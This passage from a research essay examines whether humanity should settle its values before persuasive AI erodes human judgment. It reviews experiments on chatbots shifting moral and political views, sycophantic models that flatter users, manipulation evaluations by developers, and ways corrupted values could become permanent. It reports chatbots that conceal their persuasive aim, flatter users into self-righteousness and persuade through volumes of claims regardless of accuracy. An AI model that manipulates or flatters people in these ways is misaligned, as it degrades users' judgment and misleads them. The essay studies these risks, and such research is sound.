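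This is better evidence than the Hong Kong study that a chatbot can cause a moral shift lasting two weeks. It is less clear what lasted, because the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, which participants had already judged twice and discussed with the chatbot in about 49 messages. They may have absorbed a principle, as Lyu and colleagues believe, or they may have remembered their decision about each case. New dilemmas would have helped separate these explanations.

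The two chatbots moved people toward rival outlooks by almost the same amount, 0.83 and 0.84 points. By the test that Carlsmith discussed with Shulman, this similarity is a reason to distrust the chatbots' influence. Thoughtful people defend both outlooks, so the participants' new verdicts weren't necessarily worse, but which outlook they moved toward depended on chance.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a control group that judged the dilemmas without AI. Each chatbot again shifted people toward the moral outlook it expressed. Participants then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and the torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues estimate that by making people more deontological, the deontological chatbot reduced their willingness to vote for each policy by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale.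 The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect. Because the list includes both left-wing and right-wing causes, the result looks less like a political shift than a general reluctance to approve anything new that might be wrong.

If the estimate is right, the conversations affected attitudes as well as verdicts. But the estimate covers only one way the chatbot might have influenced policy views, and people with high deontological scores may be wary of such policies for other reasons. It does not by itself show that people who had talked to the chatbot were more opposed overall than people in the control group. Participants rated the policies in the same session as the conversations, so it is unknown whether this effect lasted.

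### Shifts nobody set out to cause

The chatbots in Hong Kong and in the study by Lyu and colleagues had instructions to push people or to argue from a fixed outlook. Premise 2 also covers unintended influence, and flattery is a common source of it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own life with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of their actions. The flattering version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

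On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than people who talked to the other chatbot, and were about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so part of the gap may come from the other chatbot's criticism making people more contrite. The researchers took these ratings soon after the conversation, so the effect may have been brief. In another experiment, a flattering reply had much the same effect on these judgments whether people believed an AI or a human had written it.

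Each participant again judged a single case, but this experiment comes closer than the others to showing compromised judgment. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or take their point of view into account, and people became surer of themselves after a conversation that left out much of what they needed to judge fairly.

Only one of these studies measured priorities among values directly. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas from an online forum, one after another. One stranger, for example, had been offered a better-paid job in another city but had a partner who wanted to stay. For the second dilemma only, 150 participants first discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.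 The chatbots' instructions, which named no values, were to help people think without recommending anything or advocating any value.

After writing each piece of advice, participants filled in part of a standard questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. They read short portraits of people with various goals and rated from 1 to 6 how much each person resembled them. The researchers subtracted each participant's average rating, so that the scores would reflect what people cared about most and not how generously they rated everything. They then combined the scores for four groups of values:

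personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

Self-enhancement covers values such as achievement and power, and self-transcendence covers concern for others. Each group is weighted by the number of questions about it. A positive result means someone prioritizes their own interests over their relations with other people.

Compared with those who read the summary, people who had talked to a chatbot moved toward personal focus by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, or between a third and a half of a standard deviation. Nearly all of the shift came from self-enhancement, and people did not report caring much less about others. In the third round, with a new dilemma and no AI, the differences from the summary group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08, partly because the summary group had also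 drifted slightly toward personal focus. With 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a small remaining effect, but most of the shift had disappeared before the end of a session that typically lasted about half an hour.

Rahman and colleagues compare the shift to a compass needle briefly deflected by a nearby magnet. They think the conversations changed which values were active while people were deciding, whereas underlying priorities usually change over years. They cannot say how much of the shift came from the conversation itself, because the chats took nearly four minutes longer than reading the summary and gave people more time to think.

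A brief shift could still matter, because people often consult a chatbot while making a decision. The three companies' models also shifted judgments in the same direction. A shared shift doesn't cancel out across a population, as influences that differ from person to person tend to, so it could affect many decisions even if the effect wore off within minutes each time.

### How far this is from corrupted values

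The shifts in these experiments were modest, and when researchers gave the chatbot a direction to push in, the shifts followed it. The longest follow-up was 16 days. Both studies that found effects lasting two weeks had the chatbot try to change participants' judgments of particular cases, then asked about those same cases again. In the study where the shift faded within minutes, the chatbot was given no direction and the next question was about a new case. It is therefore hard to tell whether the lasting effects depended on deliberate persuasion or on asking the same questions again.

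None of the experiments had a chatbot deliberately try to change people's priorities and then tested those people weeks later on unfamiliar cases, which is the combination that matters most to the argument. Older research without chatbots suggests that this could have some effect. Rahman and colleagues cite a review that found small to medium effects in 25 experiments designed to change people's value priorities, and a 30-minute exercise whose effects were still detectable four weeks later.

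Repeated use might change people's views more than a single conversation does. Someone who talks to one system every day for years might make many small shifts in the same direction, or might change back after hearing other advice, as the cadets did. Newer models may also be more persuasive than GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

It is also unclear how much of the change was damage. The chatbot in Hong Kong concealed its aim, which is a good reason to object if the standard is a legitimate process. But people had given their first opinion in 13 seconds, and the chatbot then asked them to consider things a careful judge would consider, such as whether the harm was reversible. Some of the second ratings may have been better than the first. Premise 2 requires a worse and broader change, in which people judge new cases by priorities they would earlier have had good reason to reject, and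 keep doing so long after the conversations end. These experiments make that more plausible than it was when Dai described the danger in 2018, but they do not show it happening.

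## Whether there is time to settle values first

Premise 3 is that people can settle their values before persuasive AI compromises many people's judgment. To test this, we need to know how soon the damage would spread and how long settling values would take, and nobody has measured either. There is good research on how far AI can shift political opinions in one conversation, but only rough guesses about how long humanity would need to work out what it values.

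### How fast AI is becoming more persuasive

Researchers have compared many more AI models on political persuasion than on moral persuasion, though political opinions are not the same as values. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of 19 models that had been told which side to argue for, and rated it again. On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points toward the model's assigned side, compared with people who had no such conversation.

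The study also measured what makes a model more persuasive.

| What the researchers varied | Points added to the effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Picking each reply with a second model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.63 |
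| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

The researchers believe the two versions of GPT-4o are the same size, so the gap between them probably comes from post-training, the further training developers give a model after it has learned to predict text.

These results make it hard to predict how much time is left to settle values. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of everything they tested would move people 15.9 points, 6.5 more than the average. Each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.59 points, so a developer relying on size alone would need more than ten thousand times as much computing power to gain those 6.5 points. That would probably take many years, but GPT-4o gained more than half as much in under eight months without getting bigger. The reply-picking method also raised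 a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. So even if the leading companies held back their most persuasive models, other people could build fairly persuasive ones.

AI has since overtaken skilled humans at this task. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were writing to a human or an AI. AI moved political opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. It also beat professional charity fundraisers by 5.9 points. Across these experiments AI's average effect was about 14 points, compared with 11.8 for the best unmodified model in the 2025 study. Comparing the two figures doesn't establish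 a rate of growth, because the topics were different and the debaters had picked ones they thought were easy to argue.

AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its advantage disappeared against debaters they had coached using the AI's own methods. Conversations with more checkable claims also changed people's minds more, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Other evidence is less clear. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models are more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, but that telling models to use information made no overall difference.

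If volume is the main cause, the results may be weaker evidence about values than they seem. Many claims about what a housing policy would do can change someone's opinion of the policy without changing what they want from housing policy. Wei Dai worried about an AI that finds the points where a person's judgment fails, which is a different skill from producing many claims. The experiments on moral judgment used questions, comparisons and moral reasoning more than facts, and no comparable study has tracked how quickly AI is improving at that kind of persuasion.

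The political effects also faded. In the 2025 study, about two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When 2,782 people in the 2026 study rated their opinions again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. One conversation therefore does little lasting damage, and it matters more whether the effects of many conversations add up. Earlier studies often measured only the immediate effect of a single exposure. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of more than 30,000 turns from repeated conversations with AI, should help researchers fill that gap.

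### An early forecast

In 2020, before chatbots were widely used, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that tools for persuasion would improve well before AI matched humans in general. He expected gradual progress and thought good chatbots might bring it about. He doubted that AI propaganda would drive the world insane, but argued that even a modest decline in public reasoning would make it harder for society to notice and solve other problems. He gave a 5% chance that this problem would prove more important than AI alignment.

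Most of this has held up, but Kokotajlo seems to have been less right about the cause. He thought persuasion could improve a lot because AI could learn from millions of conversations which approach works on which kind of person. So far, tailoring arguments to the individual has added less than half a point. Training a model to predict persuasion from about 56,000 conversations helped weaker models but hardly helped the best commercial ones. His forecast may still come true, since companies with popular chatbots have far more conversations to learn from and can follow the same people for years.

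He also expected defenses to improve. One defense is to label messages as AI-generated, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labels did not make the messages less persuasive. If defenses lag behind, there will be less time to settle values than the growth in persuasion alone would suggest.

### What developers test for

AI developers have begun to test their models for manipulation, and if a model crossed one of their thresholds, it might seem too late to settle values first. In September 2025 Google added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out dangerous capabilities and how the company will respond to them. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the category covers models that someone could misuse to substantially and systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes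 situations. Google DeepMind (2026), the company's AI laboratory, calls this threshold exploratory.

Google tests its models for harmful manipulation with human participants. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tried the approach on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (Google DeepMind, August 2026) reports the results for the new model of that name. The model had some ability to influence what people believed and did, but not enough to reach the alert threshold, which is set below the critical level to give early warning. Google acknowledged that its tests may not bring out everything the model can do. Gemini 3.7 Flash is also one of Google's cheaper models, so the result is weak evidence of what its most capable models can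 do.

Elon Musk's company xAI used a much weaker test. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a game in which Grok tries to make another AI say a secret word within 15 turns, without using the word or letting the other AI guess it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of the games, and xAI concluded that the model posed no significant risk from advanced persuasion. But no human took part, and Grok 4.20 was also one of the six models that, taken together, out-persuaded the debaters and every other group of people in the 2026 experiments. A low score in this game is therefore poor evidence that a model can't persuade people.

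Even a good test of this kind would not show when it becomes too late to settle values first. Google's threshold covers misuse that could cause severe harm, but the damage to judgment about values described in premise 3 might happen without misuse. An AI could stay below the threshold in every conversation and still change a population's values if it nudged hundreds of millions of people in the same direction every week. Developers would have to follow users over months or years to detect such a change.

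### How long it would take to settle values

Paul Christiano's plan for protecting deliberation would have AI systems compete for money and power on people's behalf and shield those people from the competition while they worked out what they wanted. When a reader asked about the timing, he said he had imagined this taking ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation, but that biological humans might not have that long. His tentative best guess was that groups would first agree, quickly, not to let slow deliberators lose out to everyone else, and that many people would then take years or decades to finish deliberating.

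Christiano's deliberators live in a world that already has very capable AI, so this is not an estimate of how much people could settle before persuasive AI arrives. They have time because their own AIs protect them. His plan therefore depends on solving the problem of defense that he and Dai debated.

Dai would rather delay AI itself, and has called for a pause, presumably of at least several decades. People would use that time to work out what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning correct, which Dai calls solving metaphilosophy. AI could then use the answer to help people catch their own mistakes and resist manipulation. Even after the pause, humanity would have agreed only on how to reason about values, and would still have to do that reasoning.

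One commenter doubted that the plan could work even with enough time, because many people would judge any theory of good reasoning by whether it supported what they already believed. Changing their minds might require the kind of persuasion the theory was supposed to replace. The commenter also suspected that there might be no good theory to find. Dai granted that the first problem was quite likely, but thought a good theory might appeal to nearly everyone anyway, or might take so much work to apply that people would accept it before discovering which of their beliefs it overturned. The second possibility seems troubling, because people would be agreeing to the theory without knowing what it implied.

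Neither figure comes from a calculation, and both could easily be too low. People have argued for thousands of years about what they owe to strangers and animals, and another ten years may not resolve much. The figures are more useful for showing the scale of the task, since two people who have thought about it a great deal, and who disagree about how dangerous the situation is, both expect it to take many years.

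People can commit themselves faster than that. In about four months in 1787, delegates drafted the United States Constitution, which is mostly a procedure for making and changing laws. They also included a clause that prevented any amendment from letting Congress ban the import of slaves before 1808. This clause was an early commitment in the strict sense, and it protected one of the worst practices of its time from later opinion. A few months can therefore be enough to agree on a procedure, but people in a hurry may also protect whatever they must to get an agreement.

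### The delays announced in 2026

In 2026 several AI companies and politicians proposed slowing AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described some of the most concrete measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Amodei opposes a general pause but wants a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model helps to build its successor.

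These delays are tiny compared with the time Christiano and Dai have in mind. Six weeks is a little over 1% of ten years, and 90 days is about 2.5%. Even six weeks may overstate the time gained, because delaying the training of one model doesn't delay all progress by the same amount. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

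Amodei did not propose the measures to give humanity time for moral philosophy, so it would be unfair to call them failures for not providing it. But they are also poorly suited to that purpose, because they mostly delay the next model while people keep talking to the current ones. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which limits the public's exposure to some more persuasive models. The pause does not affect models that are already available, or small models that others can train to be persuasive.

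A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would go further and pause advanced AI development, but it has not become law. For now, anyone who relies on premise 3 has to assume that people will get very little extra time.

### A closing date or gradual erosion

So far this comparison has treated the window as closing on a particular date. That would be roughly right if AI suddenly became able to talk most people into almost anything, like Stuart Armstrong's imagined AI that could rewrite someone's goals in ten minutes. Human judgment would be about as good as ever until then and much worse afterward. People could spend nearly all the time before that date deliberating, if they could see it coming.

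The evidence so far looks more like gradual erosion. Persuasion has improved by a few points at a time, and each conversation has a small effect that mostly wears off. Still, gradual technical progress could cause a sudden social change. A company that updates a popular chatbot can, within days, change the model that hundreds of millions of people talk to. The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o shows that such an update can make a model noticeably more persuasive.

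If AI erodes human judgment gradually, there is no particular date by which people must settle their values. With each extra year of deliberation, they learn something but their judgment also becomes slightly less trustworthy, so they should stop when another year would do more harm than good. To find that point, they would need to know how fast they were learning and how fast their judgment was getting worse. Nobody knows either rate, and people would have to estimate both using their worsening judgment.

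Erosion may also have begun already. Kokotajlo suggested that humanity might lose influence over its future gradually over several years, and that the loss might have begun before he wrote. In the debate with Christiano, Dai argued that public reasoning had become much worse in recent years, and partly blamed cable news and social media. Dai's evidence was mostly personal observation, such as acquaintances who could not be talked out of believing that the 2020 American election was stolen. But AI has probably influenced some people's values already, since algorithms were choosing what people saw online long before chatbots could hold a conversation.

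If some erosion has already happened, people who want to fix uncorrupted values can't simply use today's. They could try the values people held in, say, 2005, before most of this influence began. But they would lose whatever people have learned since, including changes of mind that had nothing to do with AI. To keep the improvements without the damage, they would have to tell the two apart. If they could do that reliably, they would have much less need to fix values early.

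### Too little time or too little urgency

Premise 3 therefore faces a dilemma. If persuasive AI will widely compromise judgment within a few years, people do not have the ten years or more that careful deliberation seems to need. They could still commit, but to values they had not finished working out. If the damage is several decades away, they have time to settle their values well but no reason to fix them now. They would do better to spend most of that time thinking and commit near the end.

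The argument works best if the window is only slightly longer than the time people need. Suppose deliberation takes 15 years and the window closes in 20. People should then start at once, because if they waited more than five years, they would not finish in time. But even then they should commit in about 15 years, not today. They would also have to know both durations to within a few years, but guesses about how long deliberation would take range from ten years to several decades.

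One possible way out of the dilemma is to allow more time, and a pause as long as Dai wants would do that. But a society able to enforce it for decades would have shown that it can control persuasive AI and might be able to keep doing so, which would make binding later generations look less necessary. This objection is not decisive, because a pause can collapse. People who feared a collapse might want to commit while the pause lasted, though they would still have years to think first.

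It might also be possible to speed up deliberation. Christiano expects deliberation at computer speed to be far faster than among biological humans, and an AI adviser could help people find objections in a month that would otherwise take them years. But using an AI adviser would expose them to the influence they were trying to avoid while they were deciding which values to make permanent.

A more promising response is to settle fewer values. People can agree that governments should not torture children without another decade of philosophy, and they could quickly protect a short list of such principles while leaving everything else open. This largely avoids the dilemma but gives up most of the original conclusion. Persuasive AI could still change people's values on everything outside the list, including the questions they most need to keep thinking about, such as what they owe to animals or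 future people.

A supporter of early commitment could accept all this and still argue that hastily fixed values would be better than corrupted ones. But they would be giving up on settling values well, and their argument is much weaker if people whose judgment AI had compromised would later recover.

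## Whether people could recover from corrupted values

Recovery means that a person's compromised judgment returns to a state they would have endorsed before it was compromised. Premise 4 is that this would not happen. The experiments so far give that premise little support, since the political effects of a single conversation mostly faded within months, and Teng and colleagues tracked participants' moral shifts for only two weeks. The damage would be permanent only if something kept it in place long after the conversation ended.

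Sometimes values are hard to change back because ordinary life keeps reinforcing them. A town where nobody trusts strangers may stay that way for generations, though nobody decided that it should. In other cases, someone makes values permanent by doing something that later people can't undo, such as rewriting a mind so that it cannot doubt its leader. The town could still recover slowly, but the rewritten mind could recover only if someone else repaired it.

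### Values that are hard to change back

Values can outlast whatever caused them. *Position* (2026), a paper on which human values AI should follow, cites historical research that traces present values to past events, even though the institutions involved vanished long ago. It also describes how a belief can sustain itself. If everyone thinks the system is rigged, nobody starts a business that depends on trusting strangers. When someone finally tries and fails, the neighbors take the failure as proof that the system is rigged. *Position* warns that AI built to follow people's existing preferences would strengthen such beliefs by expressing them fluently.

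AI could also help sustain a belief by learning it from the people it influences. Developers train language models on what people write, the models affect what people think, and developers train the next models on what people then write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which a community with this kind of feedback and moderate mutual trust inevitably settles on a false belief. Nobody has to make the belief permanent, so the result may be a counterexample to the idea that permanence requires a deliberate act. But the result is inevitable only under the model's assumptions. Real people also look for new ideas, and the paper leaves open how far that would counteract the feedback.

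Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, studied a different source of resistance, an assistant tailored too closely to its user. They simulated a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant with an estimate of their values. The values that best fit current conditions shift as those conditions change. At every step, experience pulls each person toward the values that fit, while the assistant pulls them toward its estimate. The assistant then updates its estimate only partway toward the person's current values, so it keeps pulling them back toward what they used to value.

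If conditions change at a steady speed *v*, a single person ends up behind them by

lag = *v* × (*a* + *r*) / (*r* × *w*)

Here *a* is the strength of the assistant's influence, *r* is how fast the assistant updates its estimate, and *w* is how fast the person learns from experience. With the model's default settings (*a* = 0.1, *r* = 0.1, *w* = 0.05), the person is 40 steps behind. They would be 20 steps behind without the assistant's influence and 120 steps behind with *a* = 0.5.

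People in the model keep using an assistant as long as its estimate is close to their own values. They do not check whether those values still suit the world, so they can keep trusting an assistant that is as out of date as their values. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery makes the trap harder to escape because it hides any gap that opens between the user and the assistant.

The researchers also tested a sudden, very large change in conditions. People under weak influence (0.1) adapted quickly. People under strong influence (0.5) remained poorly adapted, and Tomašev and colleagues describe them as trapped. That may be too strong, because the simulation ran for only 150 steps. According to the model's equations, if conditions then stop changing, the assistant's estimate eventually catches up with the person, its pull disappears, and the person finishes adapting. With the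 default settings, a strongly influenced person would still have about 37% of the adjustment left to make 120 steps after the change, compared with about 6% for a weakly influenced person. This result supports a claim of slow recovery, which is much weaker than premise 4.

Institutions could slow change further. In an extended version of the model, conditions partly follow public opinion, so people who lag behind also slow their institutions. If institutions respond to opinion as fast as individuals learn, society changes at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce. The default level of AI influence lowers this from half to a third.

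The model counts any adaptation to current conditions as an improvement, which the researchers acknowledge is a limitation. If a society were abandoning human rights, an assistant that held people to their old values might protect those rights. This could appeal to a supporter of early commitment, since an assistant that had learned someone's values before persuasive AI arrived would slow their corruption. However, if the assistant learned the values after they were corrupted, it would also slow their recovery.

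Tomašev and colleagues propose that assistants should weaken their influence and update faster whenever a user's values fit the world poorly. This is easy in a simulation because the program contains the right answer. Real developers would have to estimate the right answer from indirect signals, which raises the problem of premise 1 again.

### Ways to make values permanent

Values have changed a great deal over history, but corrupted values might not change in the same way. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that past change is a poor guide to the future because it depended on limits that technology could remove. People die, they cannot choose exactly what the next generation will value, and they cannot set up institutions that reliably serve their goals after they are gone. AI-enforced constitutions might remove the third limit.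 The other routes to lasting values that MacAskill describes involve changing people themselves.

The most direct way to make corrupted values permanent is self-modification. People can already change their preferences a little through the company they keep, the media they consume or the drugs they take. MacAskill expects that they will eventually be able to do it precisely. This would be easiest for digital people, whose minds would be software that engineers could edit, but advances in brain science might make it possible for everyone else. A religious zealot could then choose a certainty that no evidence could shake. Others might give up the ability to doubt because their community expected it as proof of loyalty. Some changes would remove any motive to reverse them, such as choosing to want to obey a teacher and to want to keep wanting it. A person misled by persuasive AI could therefore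 quickly make a temporary mistake permanent.

Very long lives would block another way of recovering from corrupted values, in which the people who hold them die and others take their place. MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, could have uploaded his mind or trained an AI to imitate him closely, then filled the government, police and army with copies of himself. Medical treatments that stopped aging could also keep the same people in power indefinitely. Long life does not by itself make anyone's values permanent, though, since people who live longer also have more time to reconsider.

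Generational replacement also fails to correct corrupted values if each generation can choose the values of the next. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better views succeed them, and MacAskill thinks moral progress may be similar. But most of the new minds people create will probably be AIs, whose preferences their makers choose, and parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could design citizens who sincerely supported the regime and would never rebel. Even without a dictator, if ordinary parents and companies gave their children and AIs the moral views of their time, they would entrench those views, including any that persuasive AI had spread.

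Outside forces have also made societies change course, and MacAskill expects this to become rarer. Once people had invented nearly everything possible, no new technology would upset the existing order, and advanced AI could predict most disasters and help leaders avoid mistakes. A single dominant country would have no rivals to put pressure on it, and a world dictator would never have to listen to an opposing argument. If defense became much easier than attack, as it might between star systems, whoever settled a region could hold it indefinitely. These developments would make it easier for corrupted values to persist, though they would not cause the corruption.

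MacAskill thinks such events are fairly likely this century if AGI arrives, though he is not confident that they will happen. He expects the variance in how good the future might be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

### Communities that shut out the world

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has described how a community might keep its beliefs for centuries without editing anybody's mind. To isolate the problem, he assumes that AI does what people ask, power remains spread among many people, everyone has enough to live on, and no government decides how far an AI may help its users protect their beliefs.

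In a world with highly persuasive AI, people have good reason to fear outside influence. AI systems produce media that is extremely good at holding attention, and their labor is so cheap that almost everyone is worth manipulating. Someone who flirts with you may be following a plan from an AI that has studied you for the equivalent of years. It is reasonable for parents to want to shield their children from this.

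AI makes it much easier for a community to isolate itself. It can write ten thousand novels that share a church's values and are as gripping as secular bestsellers. It can teach calculus well without ever mentioning evolution, and read every message a child receives. Isolation today often makes it hard for a closed community's children to find good jobs outside, but that drawback disappears if nobody needs a job. If people also stop aging, the elders who made the rules may still be enforcing them a thousand years later. Shlegeris imagines a Christian homeschool group in the year 3000 that still teaches that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old.

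Many of Shlegeris's acquaintances are more optimistic, because they expect that people who thought carefully would want their beliefs to follow the evidence. He thinks they are generalizing from themselves. He argues that most people care more about a belief central to their identity than about the principle of believing whatever they would believe if they were wiser. If an AI told a devout Christian that their faith was unfounded, he thinks the Christian would switch to an AI that disagreed.

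One reader thought such communities would eventually open up, because nobody would sell a chatbot that stopped its users from ever talking to an honest one. Most people would therefore meet an honest chatbot sooner or later, and it would patiently talk them out of their mistakes. Shlegeris replied that a community has no obvious way to let in honest chatbots while keeping out dishonest ones that try to get its money. Having a trusted AI supervise every outside conversation would be a reasonable precaution, but it would keep out both kinds.

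The community in this scenario made its own early commitment when it saw that AI might change its values and blocked that influence in time. Its values are not corrupt by its own standards, and they may be better or worse than its neighbors' values. But people whom AI had already drawn into a cruel ideology could use the same filters and tutors equally well to preserve it, and would feel just as sure that they were protecting themselves.

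### Whether people come to their senses

Christiano and Dai tried to estimate the danger in their debate about protecting deliberation. Dai thought that failures to deliberate well, such as never abandoning a bad idea or asking an AI to lock one in, could easily cost humanity more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano tentatively guessed that humanity would lose 10% of that value through easy failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% through hard ones. He thought pressure from competitors might halve the easy losses but would not help with most of the hard ones.

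Neither number comes from a calculation, and both cover every kind of bad deliberation, whether or not AI causes it. Dai inferred from Christiano's lower figure that Christiano expected almost everyone to come to their senses eventually, and asked for an observation, a historical example or a mechanism to support this. The request was reasonable because past recoveries are evidence about the future only if their causes will still be present.

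Dai suggested a mechanism that would have the opposite effect. People choose their beliefs, including beliefs about what counts as good reasoning, partly to signal something about themselves, so standards of reasoning may drift at random, as fashions do. In the past, some groups happened to adopt standards that worked well, and these spread because the groups conquered others or because others copied them to keep up. On this view, the methods of the European Enlightenment spread largely through competition, and without competition nothing would correct the drift.

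This was a particular problem for Christiano, whose plan would shield people from competition while they deliberated. He admitted that he was often glad groups that reason badly would probably lose out, and that he found it a little frightening to imagine a world where others could only wait for such a group to reason better. But he saw little evidence that societies get permanently worse at reasoning. Dai agreed that there was no direct evidence, since nobody can observe the far future, but he argued that public reasoning already seemed to be getting worse quickly.

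China recovered from the Cultural Revolution after Mao Zedong, who had led it, died in 1976. Within five years, the Communist Party had officially condemned it. Christiano raised the possibility that communist China changed course only because it was failing to solve basic material problems, though he doubted it. If Mao's death and the country's poverty both contributed to this change, then very long lives and great wealth would each have made recovery less likely. The case therefore supports both Christiano's view that societies do recover and Dai's worry that they may not keep doing so.

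They disagree less about how losses become permanent. Christiano thought the easy losses would come mainly from people's ability to lock in a view that was not good enough, and he called this one of his largest concerns about AI after alignment. His optimism depends on people remaining able to change their minds.

### Limiting binding commitments

This points to the main weakness of premise 4. Compromised judgment usually becomes permanent only when someone acts on it in a way that nobody can reverse.

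| What holds corrupted values in place | How people might still recover | What would make the damage permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback between people and AI | New evidence or ideas break the cycle | Someone builds the belief into an institution that cannot change |
| Assistants that pull users toward past values | Experience slowly wins, or the assistant updates | A user forbids the assistant ever to update |
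| Closed communities | A member leaves, or lets in an outsider | Leaders put the filters beyond anyone's control |
| Very long lives | The people in power reconsider or lose power | They fix their own values or their hold on power |
| Self-modification | People refuse it | The modification itself |
| Designed successors | Their makers leave them free to change | The design itself |

Christiano preferred to restrict some kinds of binding commitment that AI would otherwise make possible. A society might ban changes to the mind that remove the ability to doubt, for example, or require that anyone who designs a new mind leave it able to revise its values. Such rules would keep recovery possible without requiring anyone to decide now which values are correct. He called them paternalistic, because they would stop people from changing themselves in ways they wanted. He also thought that totalitarian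 governments posed only a small part of the danger, so the rules would have to cover free citizens too.

Limits can prevent valuable binding commitments that people can make only early. Fin Moorhouse gives an example in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of winning 10,000 units of future resources, and the loser gets 1 unit. If each cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, it values the gamble the same as a guaranteed √(10,000 × 1) = 100 units. Splitting the resources would give each 5,000. Both should want that deal while the outcome is uncertain, but once one side is clearly ahead, it has little reason to share.

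To enforce the deal, each country might build AI systems that would hold it to the terms even if it later changed its mind. People with corrupted values could use the same technology to make those values permanent, but banning all such systems would also prevent some good treaties. One narrower restriction Moorhouse considers would allow agreements about who owns resources but not about how the owners must use them. Both countries could then still change their minds about how to use their resources, and each might notice mistakes the other had missed.

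Moorhouse also discusses testing whether people understand a commitment before they make it, letting an agreed future AI model cancel deals that were unwise from the start, limiting how much anyone can commit (say, to 10% of their future resources), and setting expiry dates. He concludes that none of these is foolproof. The first two look especially weak against persuasive AI. A person can understand a commitment and still want it for bad reasons, and the AI that reviews it later may share the fault that misled them. Caps and expiry dates are more useful because they limit the damage even if nobody recognizes it.

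Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary. MacAskill's summary, *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)*, proposes clauses that require people to reauthorize a major new institution after a set period.

A supporter of early commitment can reply that compromised people might remove the limits. The people voting on whether to renew an institution would be the ones whose judgment is in doubt. They could renew a bad institution every time, and repeal the ban on permanent commitments as soon as it constrained them. MacAskill describes how rulers could turn temporary power into permanent power. A government that is secure for 10 years could use that time to secure itself for another 20, then use those 20 years to secure itself for another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and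 thinks people may already be able to reach it.

One defense is to make the limits slow to change. Sweden, for example, can amend its constitution only if parliament passes the same change twice, with a general election in between. A similar delay before repealing a ban on permanent commitments would give a passing enthusiasm time to fade. If the effects of persuasion wear off within a year, as they mostly have in experiments with single conversations, even a short delay would help a good deal. It would help much less if people kept talking to the same persuasive systems throughout, and not at all if the government were willing to ignore the law.

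Such a rule would itself be an early commitment, because it would stop later people from easily doing something they might want to do. But it would restrict them much less than a fixed set of values would. They could adopt any moral view, as long as they and their successors could still abandon it.

The rule would also fail to cover Shlegeris's community, which could last for centuries without any binding commitment if its members chose each day to keep the filters on. To protect their ability to recover, someone would have to guarantee the members, and especially their children, some contact with outsiders and a practical way to leave. Shlegeris considers it plausible that a society might impose such rules but finds the idea illiberal, and the community would see them as forced exposure to the manipulation it was trying to escape.

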